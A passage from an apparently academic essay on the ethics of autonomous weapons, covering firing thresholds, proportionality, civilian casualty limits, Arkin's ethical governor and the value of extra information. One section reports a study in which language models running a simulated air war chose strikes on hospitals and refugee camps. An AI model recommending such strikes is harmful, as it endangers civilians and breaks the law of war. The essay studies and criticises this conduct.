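Ferzan's third objection concerns *associative duties*, which people owe to those they have a special relationship with, such as their children or friends. She argues that soldiers have such duties to each other, so the difference between killing and letting die should count for little when a comrade's life is in danger. If the weight falls from five to two, the threshold with one life on each side falls from 83 to 67 per cent. McMahan's *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"* describes how Lazar used similar duties to help justify fighting at all,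 trying to show how it can be permissible when it inevitably kills people who have done nothing to lose their right to life.

Associative duties, which people owe to those they have a special relationship with, give a soldier stronger reasons to protect a comrade than a stranger. It is less clear that they make killing an innocent third person easier to justify. A mother may save her own child from drowning before someone else's, for example, but she may not drown the other child to do it. Associative duties also matter less when the weapon is operating alone, because a commander has no such duties to a drone.

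Haque answered Ferzan and four other critics in *Reply to Parry and Viehoff, Finlay, Ferzan, and Frowe* (2019), which treats the rules for killing in the fog of war as one of four main themes. Haque and Ferzan both keep a minimum that military advantage cannot override, but they disagree about what it should consist of and whether killing should carry extra weight above it.

### Lazar's alternative to thresholds

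Lazar would abandon special thresholds altogether. *In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) considers a standard for killing like the criminal court's "beyond a reasonable doubt" and concludes that it faces "insurmountable obstacles". Lazar thinks deontologists would do better to adapt decision theory to their own view of right and wrong. *Duty and Doubt* gives two arguments for doing so, and mentions Haque as someone who gives special weight to crossing the 50:50 line.

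The first argument is that what a threshold excludes can depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose a weapon ignores any possibility with a probability below 1 per cent, and a vehicle is 97 per cent likely to be military. The weapon has to take into account the 3 per cent chance that the vehicle is civilian. But if the software lists a school bus at 0.9 per cent, an ambulance at 0.8, a lorry at 0.7 and a tractor at 0.6, the weapon ignores all four, even though the total chance that the vehicle is civilian is still 3 per cent. This is a serious problem for programmers, but a weaker objection to Haque and Ferzan, because the law and their moral theories already divide people into combatants and civilians.

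Lazar's second argument is that adjusting values can achieve anything that a special threshold achieves by adjusting probabilities. He thinks killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the soldier fired, that the victim was innocent, because taking a bigger risk with someone's life shows them more disrespect. Lazar counts that disrespect in the value of the outcome and leaves the probability unchanged.

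As an invented example, let q be the probability that the target is innocent, and multiply the loss from a mistaken killing by 1 + 9q. With one life on each side, firing then has the lower expected loss only if q × (1 + 9q) is less than 1 − q. This raises the required probability that the target is not innocent from 50 to 76 per cent, without any special rule. For the insurgent leader hidden in one of ten houses, the adjustment raises the value needed to justify a strike from about 13 times the harm of hitting a family to about 117 times. A planner who put the value that high could still bomb the house, but Haque's minimum would forbid the strike whatever value he chose.

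Lazar argues that decision theory doesn't have to be consequentialist, despite its reputation, because its numbers need only measure how strong the reasons are for or against an act. Some of those reasons can be *agent-relative*, which means they have special force for a particular person. For example, everyone has a reason to want fewer killings, but each person has an extra reason not to kill. The calculation can therefore include a duty not to kill as well as the number of deaths.

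He also rejects the idea that some values can't be compared. If killing a child and losing a tank were incomparable, even the smallest chance of killing a child would make it impossible to rank firing against holding fire. Otherwise, a commander could start with a chance that was clearly less bad than losing the tank and raise it until the two were about equal, which would make them comparable. Almost every shot in a populated area carries some chance of killing a child. Any threshold that designers choose for firing implies a comparison between these losses, so refusing to compare them doesn't make the weapon more humane.

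Lazar drops one part of the standard theory, the rule that an agent must always choose the option with the best expected result. Deontologists think people may sometimes do less than the best, as when someone declines to risk his own life to save a stranger. The firing formula can therefore show when a shot is permissible without requiring it. But a unit whose job is to protect a town has much less freedom to hold fire.

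Moral absolutists go further than most deontologists by holding that no number of lesser goods can outweigh certain things, such as saving a life. Critics say this makes sensible choices under risk impossible, because an absolutist would have to give up any number of lesser goods to avoid the slightest danger to a life. In *Axiological absolutism and risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that ordinary expected utility theory can solve this problem.

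The mathematics can produce a minimum probability for firing, without a special rule, if lesser losses add up towards a ceiling. Suppose that no number of destroyed empty trucks can amount to more than half the loss of one innocent life. A weapon protecting only trucks would then need a probability above 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67 per cent, that its target was hostile, however many trucks were at risk. But the thousandth truck lost would matter less than the first, so whether a shot is worth taking would depend on what the army has already lost elsewhere.

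Underwood, a US Army officer who fought in western Baghdad in 2005, felt that the people most responsible for the conflict were not the ones suffering from it. In *Moral Reasoning and Action in War* (2019), he argues that when somebody has to suffer harm, it should fall on those most responsible for the situation, and he extends this idea to decisions under uncertainty. Someone only slightly responsible may have to bear the harm if every other way of distributing it is worse. One of the three armed men might be a paid lookout, for example, and on this approach the loss from killing him by mistake would lie between the loss for a fighter and the loss for an innocent farmer. A camera would rarely show which he was, and the law is mostly concerned with whether a person is a lawful target, not with how much he is to blame for the war.

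### One shot and a thousand shots

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith describe a problem for probability thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. He may be doing it on purpose, in which case shooting him is permissible, or he may be innocent, in which case an absolutist forbids it. An absolutist might therefore allow the shot if the skier is at least 95 per cent likely to be guilty. But there could also be a second skier, heading for a different slope above ten other people. If each skier is 96 per cent likely to be guilty and the two cases are independent, the rule allows each shot. The chance that both skiers are guilty is only about 92 per cent, however, so the same rule seems to forbid shooting both.

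This problem grows when an army copies one setting across a fleet. If each shot has a 96 per cent chance of being correct, the fleet will more likely than not have attacked at least one person or object by mistake by the seventeenth shot. After 1,000 shots, a mistake is practically certain, and the expected number is 40.

Applying the threshold to the fleet as a whole would make the required certainty depend on how someone groups the shots, much as the 1 per cent rule depended on how the software listed civilian vehicles. To keep the chance of even one mistake in 1,000 shots below 5 per cent, each shot would have to be about 99.995 per cent certain, an error rate of one in 19,500. If the army divided the fleet among ten commanders and applied the rule to each, an error rate of one in 1,950 would be enough. Civilians would then face ten times the risk from each shot because the chain of command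 had changed.

A defender of thresholds can reply that rights belong to individuals, so the second skier's claim not to be shot depends on the evidence about him, not on whether there is another skier on another slope. On this view, the two shots are permissible together because each is permissible alone. This seems right for the skiers but harder to accept for the fleet, because it gives the army no reason to treat 40 false engagements differently from one.

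Expected loss avoids the contradiction because the losses from individual shots are added together. Suppose a false engagement is 20 times as bad as a missed threat, and each of 1,000 targets is 96 per cent likely to be a threat. Firing at all of them produces an expected loss of 800, while holding fire every time produces 960, so firing passes the test both for each shot and for the policy as a whole. If a false engagement is 30 times as bad, the figures are 1,200 and 960, and firing fails in both cases. The break-even ratio is 24 whether the army fires once or 1,000 times, so judging the policy instead of the single shot makes no difference, provided that the probability is 96 per cent for every shot and the losses can be added.

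In practice, 96 per cent is likely to be an average. If 900 of the shots are at 99.5 per cent and the other 100 are at 64.5 per cent, the average is still 96 per cent and the fleet should still expect 40 false engagements, but about 35 of them come from the doubtful 100. Refusing those 100 shots would give up about 65 real targets and avoid nearly nine-tenths of the mistakes. A commander who approves the policy based on its average also accepts these doubtful shots, which are justified only if a mistake is less than twice as bad as a miss.

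Copying the software also makes errors cluster. If mistakes were independent, the total would usually fall between about 28 and 52. But if all the weapons share a flaw, there could be a 96 per cent chance of no mistakes and a 4 per cent chance of 1,000. The expected number is 40 in both cases, so a calculation that only adds up expected losses treats them as equal. Many governments would find the second case much more frightening, and could account for this by counting the thousandth mistake as worse than the first. Human soldiers make mistakes too, but a whole army is less likely to misidentify the same type of tractor at the same time.

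An army might defend the policy with the most familiar argument for minimising expected loss, which is that it produces the best results in the long run. In his objections to standard decision theory, Lazar rejects this argument because deontologists don't accept that good results later can excuse wrongdoing now. If the fleet destroyed a family's car, the army would give them a weak answer by saying only that the setting had worked well elsewhere. It would need to show that it had strong evidence about that car, and that people were in danger from what the car seemed to be.

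The most convincing approach is to judge both the shot and the policy. Each person targeted has a claim not to be attacked on weak evidence, so every shot should meet a minimum standard of evidence, whatever the average. The total matters too, because whoever chooses the setting makes a single decision that will foreseeably cause about 40 false engagements. Unlike a soldier who fires once at 96 per cent and can reasonably hope he is right, the fleet's designer knows that some shots will be wrong and has to be able to defend the policy despite that.

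### Killing and letting die by machine

A missile interceptor has no duties, because it cannot understand that anyone has a claim on it. So when it stays in its launcher, it doesn't let people die in the sense that a lifeguard who fails to act does. One could conclude that its software should ignore the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, and should minimize deaths. Lazar warns that if nobody develops a decision theory for deontologists, "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists".

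The conclusion doesn't follow, because people decide to build the weapon and send it out. Someone who lays a landmine and goes home has killed the person who steps on it a year later. In the same way, an army that launches an autonomous weapon kills the passengers when the weapon attacks a bus, even if nobody was watching. The weight on killing expresses the army's duty. Its engineers can include that weight by setting the loss ratio at 5 instead of 1, and the software doesn't need to understand the reason.

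A thought experiment supports applying the distinction between killing and failing to protect to people rather than to individual drones. Suppose an army has two drones in the air. One malfunctions and dives towards a market, where it will kill five people. The other can shoot it down over a street, but the wreckage will kill one person. If each drone counted as a separate agent, the second would be doing harm to prevent harm by another agent. If killing counts ten times as much as failing to protect, the loss from firing would be 10 and the loss from holding fire 5, so the second drone would hold fire. But both drones belong to the same army, which will have killed five people if the second drone holds fire and one if it fires. The weight of ten then applies to both options and cancels out, so the drone should fire, which is surely the right answer.

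By the same reasoning, an army that leaves the last step of an attack to a machine still kills the victims rather than letting them die. Suppose a weapon attacks automatically unless an operator presses a button within ten seconds. An operator who sees a school bus on the screen and does nothing has, in a narrow sense, only allowed the attack. But the army has killed the children, because it launched the weapon and chose a system that attacks unless someone stops it.

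Missed threats are harder to judge, because the army may have removed protection that people already had. If it puts an interceptor in a town that had no defence, it has failed to help the people the interceptor doesn't save. If it first sends away human guards who would have stopped the attack, the residents have a stronger complaint, especially if they stayed in the town because of the guards. The weight on killing should then be smaller, because the army's own decision contributed to the deaths from missed threats as well as those from mistaken fire.

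The designer also lacks some of a soldier's excuses. People may forgive a frightened 19-year-old who fires at 60 per cent certainty because he has two seconds to decide and thinks he is about to die. A designer who writes 60 per cent into the software has months to think and is in no danger. The designer can still defend that threshold if it is justified because it protects other soldiers, but shouldn't copy it if people tolerate it only because they can't expect better from someone in terror.

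## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

A weapon that has correctly identified a tank may still have to hold fire, because the shot could kill people nearby. The rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. A firing threshold cannot settle whether the harm would be excessive, because the threshold concerns only what the detected object is.

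### What the rule asks

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I forbids civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage ...". The words "concrete and direct" exclude vague hopes, such as that an attack will shorten the war. Chatham House (2018) calls this rule the clearest sign of the balance between military necessity and humanity in the law of war.

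Article 57 requires planners and commanders to take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, to refrain from an attack expected to cause excessive harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive. Failing to take feasible precautions can make an attack unlawful even if the harm is not excessive. If bombing a depot at noon would kill three people and bombing it at night would kill nobody, an attacker who can wait until night must do so. The duty to cancel is difficult to apply to autonomous weapons, because a person or the system has to detect a change, such as a family walking into the yard, and still be able to stop the attack.

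Schmitt and Schauss's inequality deals with doubt about the target's identity, which is a separate question from proportionality but also affects it. A planner who is 80 per cent sure that a truck carries ammunition should count only 80 per cent of the advantage of destroying it, but all of the expected harm to the family in the house beside it.

The philosopher Zając (2023) divides the proportionality judgement into three steps: estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. All three depend on what the commander could know before the attack. The number of people killed therefore does not determine whether a strike complied with the proportionality rule, since a careful strike may kill 20 people and a reckless one may happen to kill nobody.

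Software already helps with the first step, which is largely the physics of how far fragments fly and which walls collapse. Deciding which deaths to include is harder. If a strike on a bridge also cuts a city's electricity, some people may die days later because they couldn't phone for an ambulance. Lawyers disagree about whether such deaths count, but Zając argues that morally they must, since attackers can predict them. He suggests loading the locations of power plants and waterworks into the weapon's memory before it flies, with restrictions on attacks near them.

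### Harm and advantage have no common unit

Civilian harm and military advantage are both uncertain, so a planner has to weight each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose an army wants to bomb a command post beside a block of flats. There is an 80 per cent chance that the bomb lands as intended and kills one civilian, and a 20 per cent chance that it drifts and kills ten. The expected harm is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 deaths. The strike would delay an enemy assault by five days if the bomb lands as intended and the staff are inside, and there is a 60 per cent chance that they are inside. The expected advantage is 0.8 × 0.6 × 5, or 2.4 days.

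The planner cannot calculate how many days of delay are worth 2.8 deaths, because the two have no common unit of measurement. Philosophers call such values *incommensurable*. Lazar rejects the stronger claim that nobody can compare them at all, and in extreme cases people compare them easily. Most would think 2.8 deaths too many for a ten-minute delay but acceptable for ending a siege. Zając gives the example of saving Notre-Dame cathedral, which some people might think worth one life and others ten, while a thousand seems clearly excessive. He thinks anyone who claimed to know the exact figure would seem insane.

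An average can hide how bad the worst case is, as it can when a whole fleet shares a flaw. A commander might accept the bomb beside the flats but refuse a strike with a 1 per cent chance of killing 280 people, although the expected harm is the same.

The comparison is simplest when lives are at stake on both sides. Zając retells the case of an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men. After trying other ways to drive the occupants out of a building, he fired missiles at it, killing a mother and child he knew were inside. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that a nation must weigh its soldiers' lives and those of enemy civilians roughly equally. By that standard, the strike was acceptable if the two wounded men would otherwise have died. It would not have been acceptable with two mothers and four children in the building, and the captain would have had to find another way or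 lose his men.

The law is less demanding than Hurka's standard, because it forbids only *excessive* harm. An attack whose harm slightly outweighs its military advantage is still lawful, and the statute of the International Criminal Court makes an attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly" excessive. Haque would instead require attackers to hold fire unless the attack is clearly proportionate. In the command post example, people could disagree about whether 2.4 days justify 2.8 deaths, so the law would probably allow the bombing and Haque's rule would forbid it.

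### How far experts disagree

If experts reached similar answers in such cases, a designer could copy those answers. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), philosopher Daniel Statman of the University of Haifa, public policy researcher Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan of the Hebrew University, and their colleagues tested whether experts agree. They gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academics from 11 countries who work on the law or ethics of war, and asked how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each. They also put the same questions to 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens.

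The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes research on whether people's answers converged, responded to relevant factors and resisted bias. The academics and officers, unlike the ordinary citizens, responded well to relevant factors, but they disagreed with each other about how many deaths would be excessive.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose one expert would accept two civilian deaths for a minor target and six for a major one, while another would accept 20 and 60. Both accept three times as many deaths for the major target, so both respond sensibly to its value. But if a strike on the major target is expected to kill ten civilians, the first expert must call it excessive and the second must allow it.

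Answers also varied by nationality. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers did, and Americans and non-Americans differed greatly in how much they agreed among themselves. An army that bought a weapon with limits set by another country's officers might therefore be adopting a standard its own officers would reject. Two hypothetical scenarios cannot show what these people would approve in a real war, where they might be angry or afraid, but there is little reason to expect pressure to make their answers more alike.

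Sulitzeanu-Kenan says the researchers had hoped experts would help them find a number that, multiplied by a target's military value, would give the permitted number of civilian deaths. The experts couldn't provide one. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the institute, concludes that armies should concentrate on the process before an attack and on investigating the harm afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article on the study, questions whether experts can give practical guidance and turns to virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who decides. That approach might help armies choose and train commanders, but it doesn't help engineers design a missile, because they can't give it good character.

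### Matrices and casualty limits

Armies and scholars have nevertheless tried to make the rule easier to apply. J. D. Wright, for example, rates both the harm and the advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. An attack passes if the advantage is substantial and the harm marginal, and fails if the reverse is true. He considers an attack proportionate when the ratings are equal, but advises against it in a campaign against insurgents. Zając objects that people will argue about what counts as "moderate" just as they argued about what counts as "excessive". With separate ratings, though, two officers can at least see whether they disagree about the harm or the advantage.

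The US military has used an estimate of civilian deaths called the *non-combatant casualty value*. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives two examples from the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, who relied on leaked documents and testimony. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the military classed a strike as high-collateral if it estimated 30 civilian deaths, and the strike then needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. In Afghanistan in 2008, the figure for urban strikes was reportedly 35. Rules of engagement are often secret, so these may not be the current values.

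The American numbers determined who had to approve a strike, but a strike below the threshold of 30 could still be unlawful. Killing 29 civilians to destroy one empty truck would be excessive regardless of the approval rules, while killing 31 might not be excessive if it stopped a chemical attack on a city.

The Israeli army reportedly used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published accounts from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender marked. The army reportedly authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let officers risk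 killing up to 20 civilians in a strike.

The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its procedures require assessing the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive. In response to the *Times*, it acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said its forces had followed the law.

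If the officers' account is accurate, the figures depended on the target's rank, and they can be tested against Hurka's rate. At that rate, killing 20 civilians along with one junior militant would be justified only if his death saved about 20 soldiers. Hurka lets a nation give its own civilians more weight than the enemy's, so saving fewer of its own civilians might be enough. But few junior fighters can have posed so great a danger, particularly at home at night, where the officers said many strikes took place.

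### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin tried to build the weighing into the weapon itself. In 2006 he proposed the project to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. He and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each lethal action before the robot carries it out. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. They tested a prototype on a simulated drone, which worked through these steps:

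1. The drone's control software proposes an attack. In the tests it proposed attacking every enemy it identified.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" and "the target is near a cultural landmark". It also checks that the identification is certain enough.
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions, some from the law of war and others from the mission's orders. A single violation blocks the attack.
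4. It looks for an order that requires the attack, for instance that the drone must engage enemy convoys. Without one, it blocks the attack.
5. It takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would do the least harm without violating a prohibition. It then compares that harm with a limit set by the target's military importance. If the harm is too great, it tries a less effective weapon.
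6. If a weapon passes, the drone fires. Otherwise the governor substitutes the "null response", which means that the drone holds fire and resumes its mission. The governor also reports the reason so that an operator or the planning software can try something else.

The limits in the fifth step come from a table that resembles Wright's. Its values are hypothetical.

| Military importance | Highest civilian harm allowed |
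|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other test, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and let the drone fire.

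The taxi test shows that the governor's search for a weapon is flawed, because it starts with the most effective weapon and stops as soon as one passes. In the prototype, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of stopping a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and could harm civilians up to 20 feet away. The drone carried four Hellfires, which would have had about a 59 per cent chance of at least one success if each shot were independent. A planner might well have accepted that lower chance to spare the taxi, but the governor did not compare the two options. Article 57 requires planners to consider the choice of weapon when they try to minimise harm, so the order of the search also matters legally.

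The governor never directly counts the downsides of holding fire. When it adds up the harm, it includes civilians, buildings and friendly troops that the drone's weapon might hit, but not people whom the surviving enemy might kill. The downsides of holding fire affect the decision only through the target's military importance, which people rate from 1 to 5. An order to engage convoys doesn't add a penalty for holding fire either, because the governor processes the order only after checking the prohibitions.

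Suppose the convoy is carrying rockets that have an even chance of killing ten people in a nearby town, and the bomb would certainly kill one person in the taxi. The expected loss is five deaths if the weapon holds fire and 1.5 if it fires, made up of the person in the taxi plus 0.5 for the one-in-ten chance that the bomb fails. The governor holds fire if someone has rated the convoy 1, and fires if they have rated it 2 and one death counts as low harm. The five expected deaths affect the decision only if that person considered them when choosing the rating.

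The prohibitions ignore the harm that holding fire can cause. The cemetery rule depends only on whether the governor has identified the target and whether a landmark is nearby. It would block an attack on soldiers firing rockets from among the graves just as it blocked an attack on mourners. Arkin deliberately made the governor a bottleneck. A weapon that holds fire by default is safer for people near its targets, but if it is defending a town, that default could get residents killed.

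In an earlier report quoted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), Arkin called the first steps towards such a robot "very preliminary". The prototype's tests showed that the software followed its rules in two simulated situations, but they could not show that the rules were good or that a real drone could tell a taxi with passengers from an empty one. *Communications of the ACM* expressed doubt that the Pentagon would ever use the system.

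### Zając's three solutions

Zając accepts that no software below human intelligence can decide what civilian harm is excessive. He argues that software doesn't have to if people decide in advance or if no civilians are at risk. He offers three solutions.

The armed force **keeps the weapon away from civilians** by using it only where it will not endanger them, such as at sea, in the air, in deserts or in fortified areas. Elsewhere, the weapon has to take enough precautions to remove the danger or hold fire. It might fly closer to get a more precise shot, since it has no crew to lose. Zając's view that almost all aerial targets would be unproblematic is too optimistic for air defence over cities, because a drone shot down above a housing estate can hit people below.

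A commander can assess an important target, such as a railway junction, beforehand and decide how much civilian harm would be excessive. When the weapon arrives, it estimates the harm and breaks off the attack if the estimate exceeds that limit. Human pilots already carry out strikes on similar terms. The commander's judgement can become outdated, though, if the target's military value changes. A rail link will probably be just as useful to the enemy tomorrow, but a building at the centre of a battle may lose its importance within an hour.

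One approach is to set a limit on civilian deaths for a whole class of targets. Every few days, commanders decide how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to destroy, for example, any enemy tank in one sector. The weapon then searches for tanks and applies the limit. It cannot detect whether a tank is blocking a vital road, so it counts only the basic advantage of the enemy having one tank fewer. Zając expects this to make the weapon more cautious than a human crew.

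Assigning each target a value in civilian lives has attracted the most criticism. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso says this trivialises the judgement, and Louise Doswald-Beck, another lawyer, says nobody can state that a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając replies that reasonable people would usually accept one civilian death to destroy a tank and would reject a hundred. If even that comparison is impossible, he asks, what are commanders and judges doing when they apply the proportionality rule?

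His reply defends having a limit more than it defends any particular limit. The number could still be anywhere between one and a hundred, and the experiment by Statman and his colleagues suggests that experts would choose very different numbers. Zając's approach is most convincing if commanders set the limit near the bottom of that range, where few people would object. Even Haque might accept a strike within such a limit as clearly proportionate. With a limit that low, however, the weapon may spare a tank because three farmers are standing nearby, and the tank may kill a dozen people the next day.

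Zając concedes another weakness, which is that a weapon would probably fail to recognise some abandoned tanks and might kill civilians for almost no gain. He wants commanders to allow for this when they set the limit. If a quarter of the tanks in a sector are abandoned, the average advantage of a strike falls by about a quarter, so the limit should fall too. This keeps the limit right on average, but the weapon could still kill civilians near an abandoned tank.

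A limit on civilian deaths per strike also leaves the total uncapped. If the limit is two civilians per tank, a fleet that destroys 300 tanks may kill up to 600 civilians without exceeding it. The military advantage of destroying each tank may also shrink, because the three-hundredth tank matters less to an enemy who is already retreating. Commanders would therefore have to revise the limit per tank as the campaign went on, and might also set a limit for the whole sector.

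### Simulated commanders

Three studies from 2025 include proportionality, or the civilian harm it limits, in computer simulations. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* examines how software should combine a score for force protection, meaning the safety of one's own troops, with a score for proportionality. It compares two invented scenarios in which an army might use an autonomous weapon. On average, the first scores 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10.

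| Weighting method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the scores | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Comparison between the two attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.5** | 9.0 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |

The ranking depends on the choice of method, and it reverses when the method includes a human expert. The first scenario ranks highest whenever force protection has more than about 46 per cent of the weight.

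None of the three methods measures how much a civilian life matters. The first two derive the weights from how the scores vary, on the principle that an attribute is of little use to a commander if it hardly changes. In the study's example, casualties should receive less weight if they are high in every scenario. This makes some sense for choosing between two plans that would kill the same number of people, but not for deciding whether either plan is acceptable.

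The method with the expert looks more humane partly by accident, because it gives more weight to an attribute when the simulation departs further from what the expert expected. Proportionality received 93 per cent of the weight because the expert's guess about it was less accurate, and a perfect guess would have reduced its weight to zero. The study also drew its 1,200 samples from a statistical distribution instead of a simulated battle, and assumed that someone had already found a good way to score proportionality, which is the hardest part of the problem.

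*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates an hour in which a planner and a decision-support system assess a cyberattack on a coastal city's air defences. The attack would help aircraft get through but could also cut hospital data links and disrupt shipping. Equations track the planner's expertise, the software's competence and authority, and the trust between planner and software. For the first 30 minutes, the balance slightly favours attacking. Then trust collapses, the software loses its authority and the military advantage turns negative.

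Maathuis and Cools conclude that the balance is fragile when uncertainty is high. But in their model, the military advantage falls partly because it depends on how much authority the software has. In a real attack, a planner's loss of trust in a computer would not change the value of switching off the air defences for an hour. The simulation is more useful for understanding how a team might work together than for judging whether the attack would be proportionate.

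Drinkall tested language models as decision-makers in a fictional air war. In each game, one model ran all six countries, and each country chose up to three actions per turn for 14 turns. Of the 30 available actions, 15 were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model played 30 games, ten in each of three regions. The harm scores in the table are rough estimates of civilian deaths per strike on a dual-use or civilian target.

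| Model | Civilian strikes per game | Games with at least one | Dual-use strikes per game | Harm score, early to late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 | 24.9 to 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 | 13.4 to 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 | 12.5 to 23.3 |

All three models sometimes chose strikes that no proportionality judgement could justify, because an army may never make civilians its target. They also chose more harmful targets as the war went on. The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a game, so at least about one in 73 of LLaMA's actions was a civilian strike. Even at that rate, a model that sometimes recommends bombing a hospital is not a safe adviser. The only statistically clear difference in how often the models struck civilian targets was between LLaMA and Gemini, and the region had little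 effect.

Drinkall warns that offering the models so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and the study has no human players for comparison. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave better or worse. The harm scores are also crude, because each is the average of three past attacks. A strike on any railway station counts as 30 deaths, whether the station is full or closed for the night.

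The scores also leave out much of what proportionality covers. A strike on a military target gets no harm score, even if the target is a command bunker beside a school. The scores do not measure military advantage either, so an attack on a station could score high whether it was pointless or stopped an invasion. The benchmark can therefore identify models that recommend plainly unlawful targets, but not whether a model weighs harm against advantage well when the target is lawful.

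### Whether a visible number helps

Supporters of explicit limits argue that commanders who judge without a stated limit still apply one, but nobody can check it. Commanders tend to overrate the advantage of their own plans and to value their troops above foreign civilians, and a vague rule makes it easier for these biases to affect the decision. A pilot who badly wants a strike to go ahead may also lower the estimate of civilian deaths to get it below the limit, as Zając points out, whereas software has no such wish. A written limit at least applies equally to similar villages, and outsiders can object to it. People could argue publicly about accepting 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant only because the officers had named a figure.

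Critics reply that a numerical limit on expected civilian deaths can make an opinion look like a calculation. An officer who sees a limit of 20 on a screen can't tell from it why the limit isn't 2, and may feel that the moral question has already been answered. The person who chose the limit may be far away or no longer in the job. Planners may also come to treat the limit as an allowance. If the limit is 20 and a plan is expected to kill 12 civilians, a tired team has less reason to look for a plan that would kill 2.

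Errors in the estimates make this worse. Suppose 100 possible strikes would each kill 25 civilians on average, but an unreliable method estimates 15 deaths for half of them and 35 for the rest. If the limit is 20, the army approves only the 50 strikes whose harm was underestimated. All 50 comply with the limit on paper, and the army expects 750 deaths, but about 1,250 people die.

An investigator could discover that error by counting the dead, but only if the army had recorded its estimates, which is a strong reason to write down the expected harm. No count can show that 20 was the right limit, because the limit is a value judgment rather than a prediction. The critics are therefore right about the limit, but leaving it unstated would make it harder to challenge and no better justified.

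A numerical limit on expected civilian harm is most useful for stopping an attack or referring it to a more senior officer. The greatest danger is that an estimate below the limit will be treated as permission to fire. A decision-support system could show the officer the estimate, its range of error and the military advantage claimed for the target, and prompt the officer for reasons even when the estimate is below the limit. An autonomous weapon cannot give its own reasons, so the commander would have to record them before launch, including why the limit for a tank was two civilians rather than one.

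## Waiting for more information or asking a person

The limits a commander sets before launch cannot settle every case. When the evidence about a contact does not clearly favor firing or holding fire, a weapon may still be able to look again or ask a person. Both take time, and a real threat may strike in the meantime.

### What a second look is worth

Suppose a weapon guarding a base detects a vehicle that is 80 per cent likely to be hostile. Its designers count a false engagement as a loss of 20 and a missed threat as a loss of 5. Firing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4, and holding fire has an expected loss of 0.8 × 5 = 4. The 80 per cent probability is exactly at the firing threshold, so the calculation favours neither option.

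Now suppose the weapon has a second sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the vehicle is hostile or harmless. The weapon fires if this sensor indicates a threat and otherwise holds fire. It can still go wrong in two ways:

- The vehicle is harmless, but the sensor indicates a threat: 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.4
- The vehicle is hostile, but the sensor indicates no threat: 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

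The expected loss falls from 4 to 0.8. Decision theorists call the difference, 3.2, the *value of information*. Waiting for the second sensor is worthwhile if the delay itself adds less than 3.2 to the expected loss. Even a perfect sensor would reduce the expected loss by only 4, so no check could justify a delay that added more than that.

The second sensor is useful only because its reading can change the decision. A hostile reading raises the probability to 97 per cent, well above the threshold, and a harmless reading lowers it to 31 per cent. The next table shows what the same sensor is worth at other starting probabilities.

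| Probability of hostility before the check | Expected loss without the check | Expected loss with the check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

At 99 per cent, the weapon should fire even if the second sensor indicates a harmless vehicle, so waiting has no benefit. Waiting also has no benefit at 20 per cent, because the weapon should hold fire whatever the second sensor indicates.

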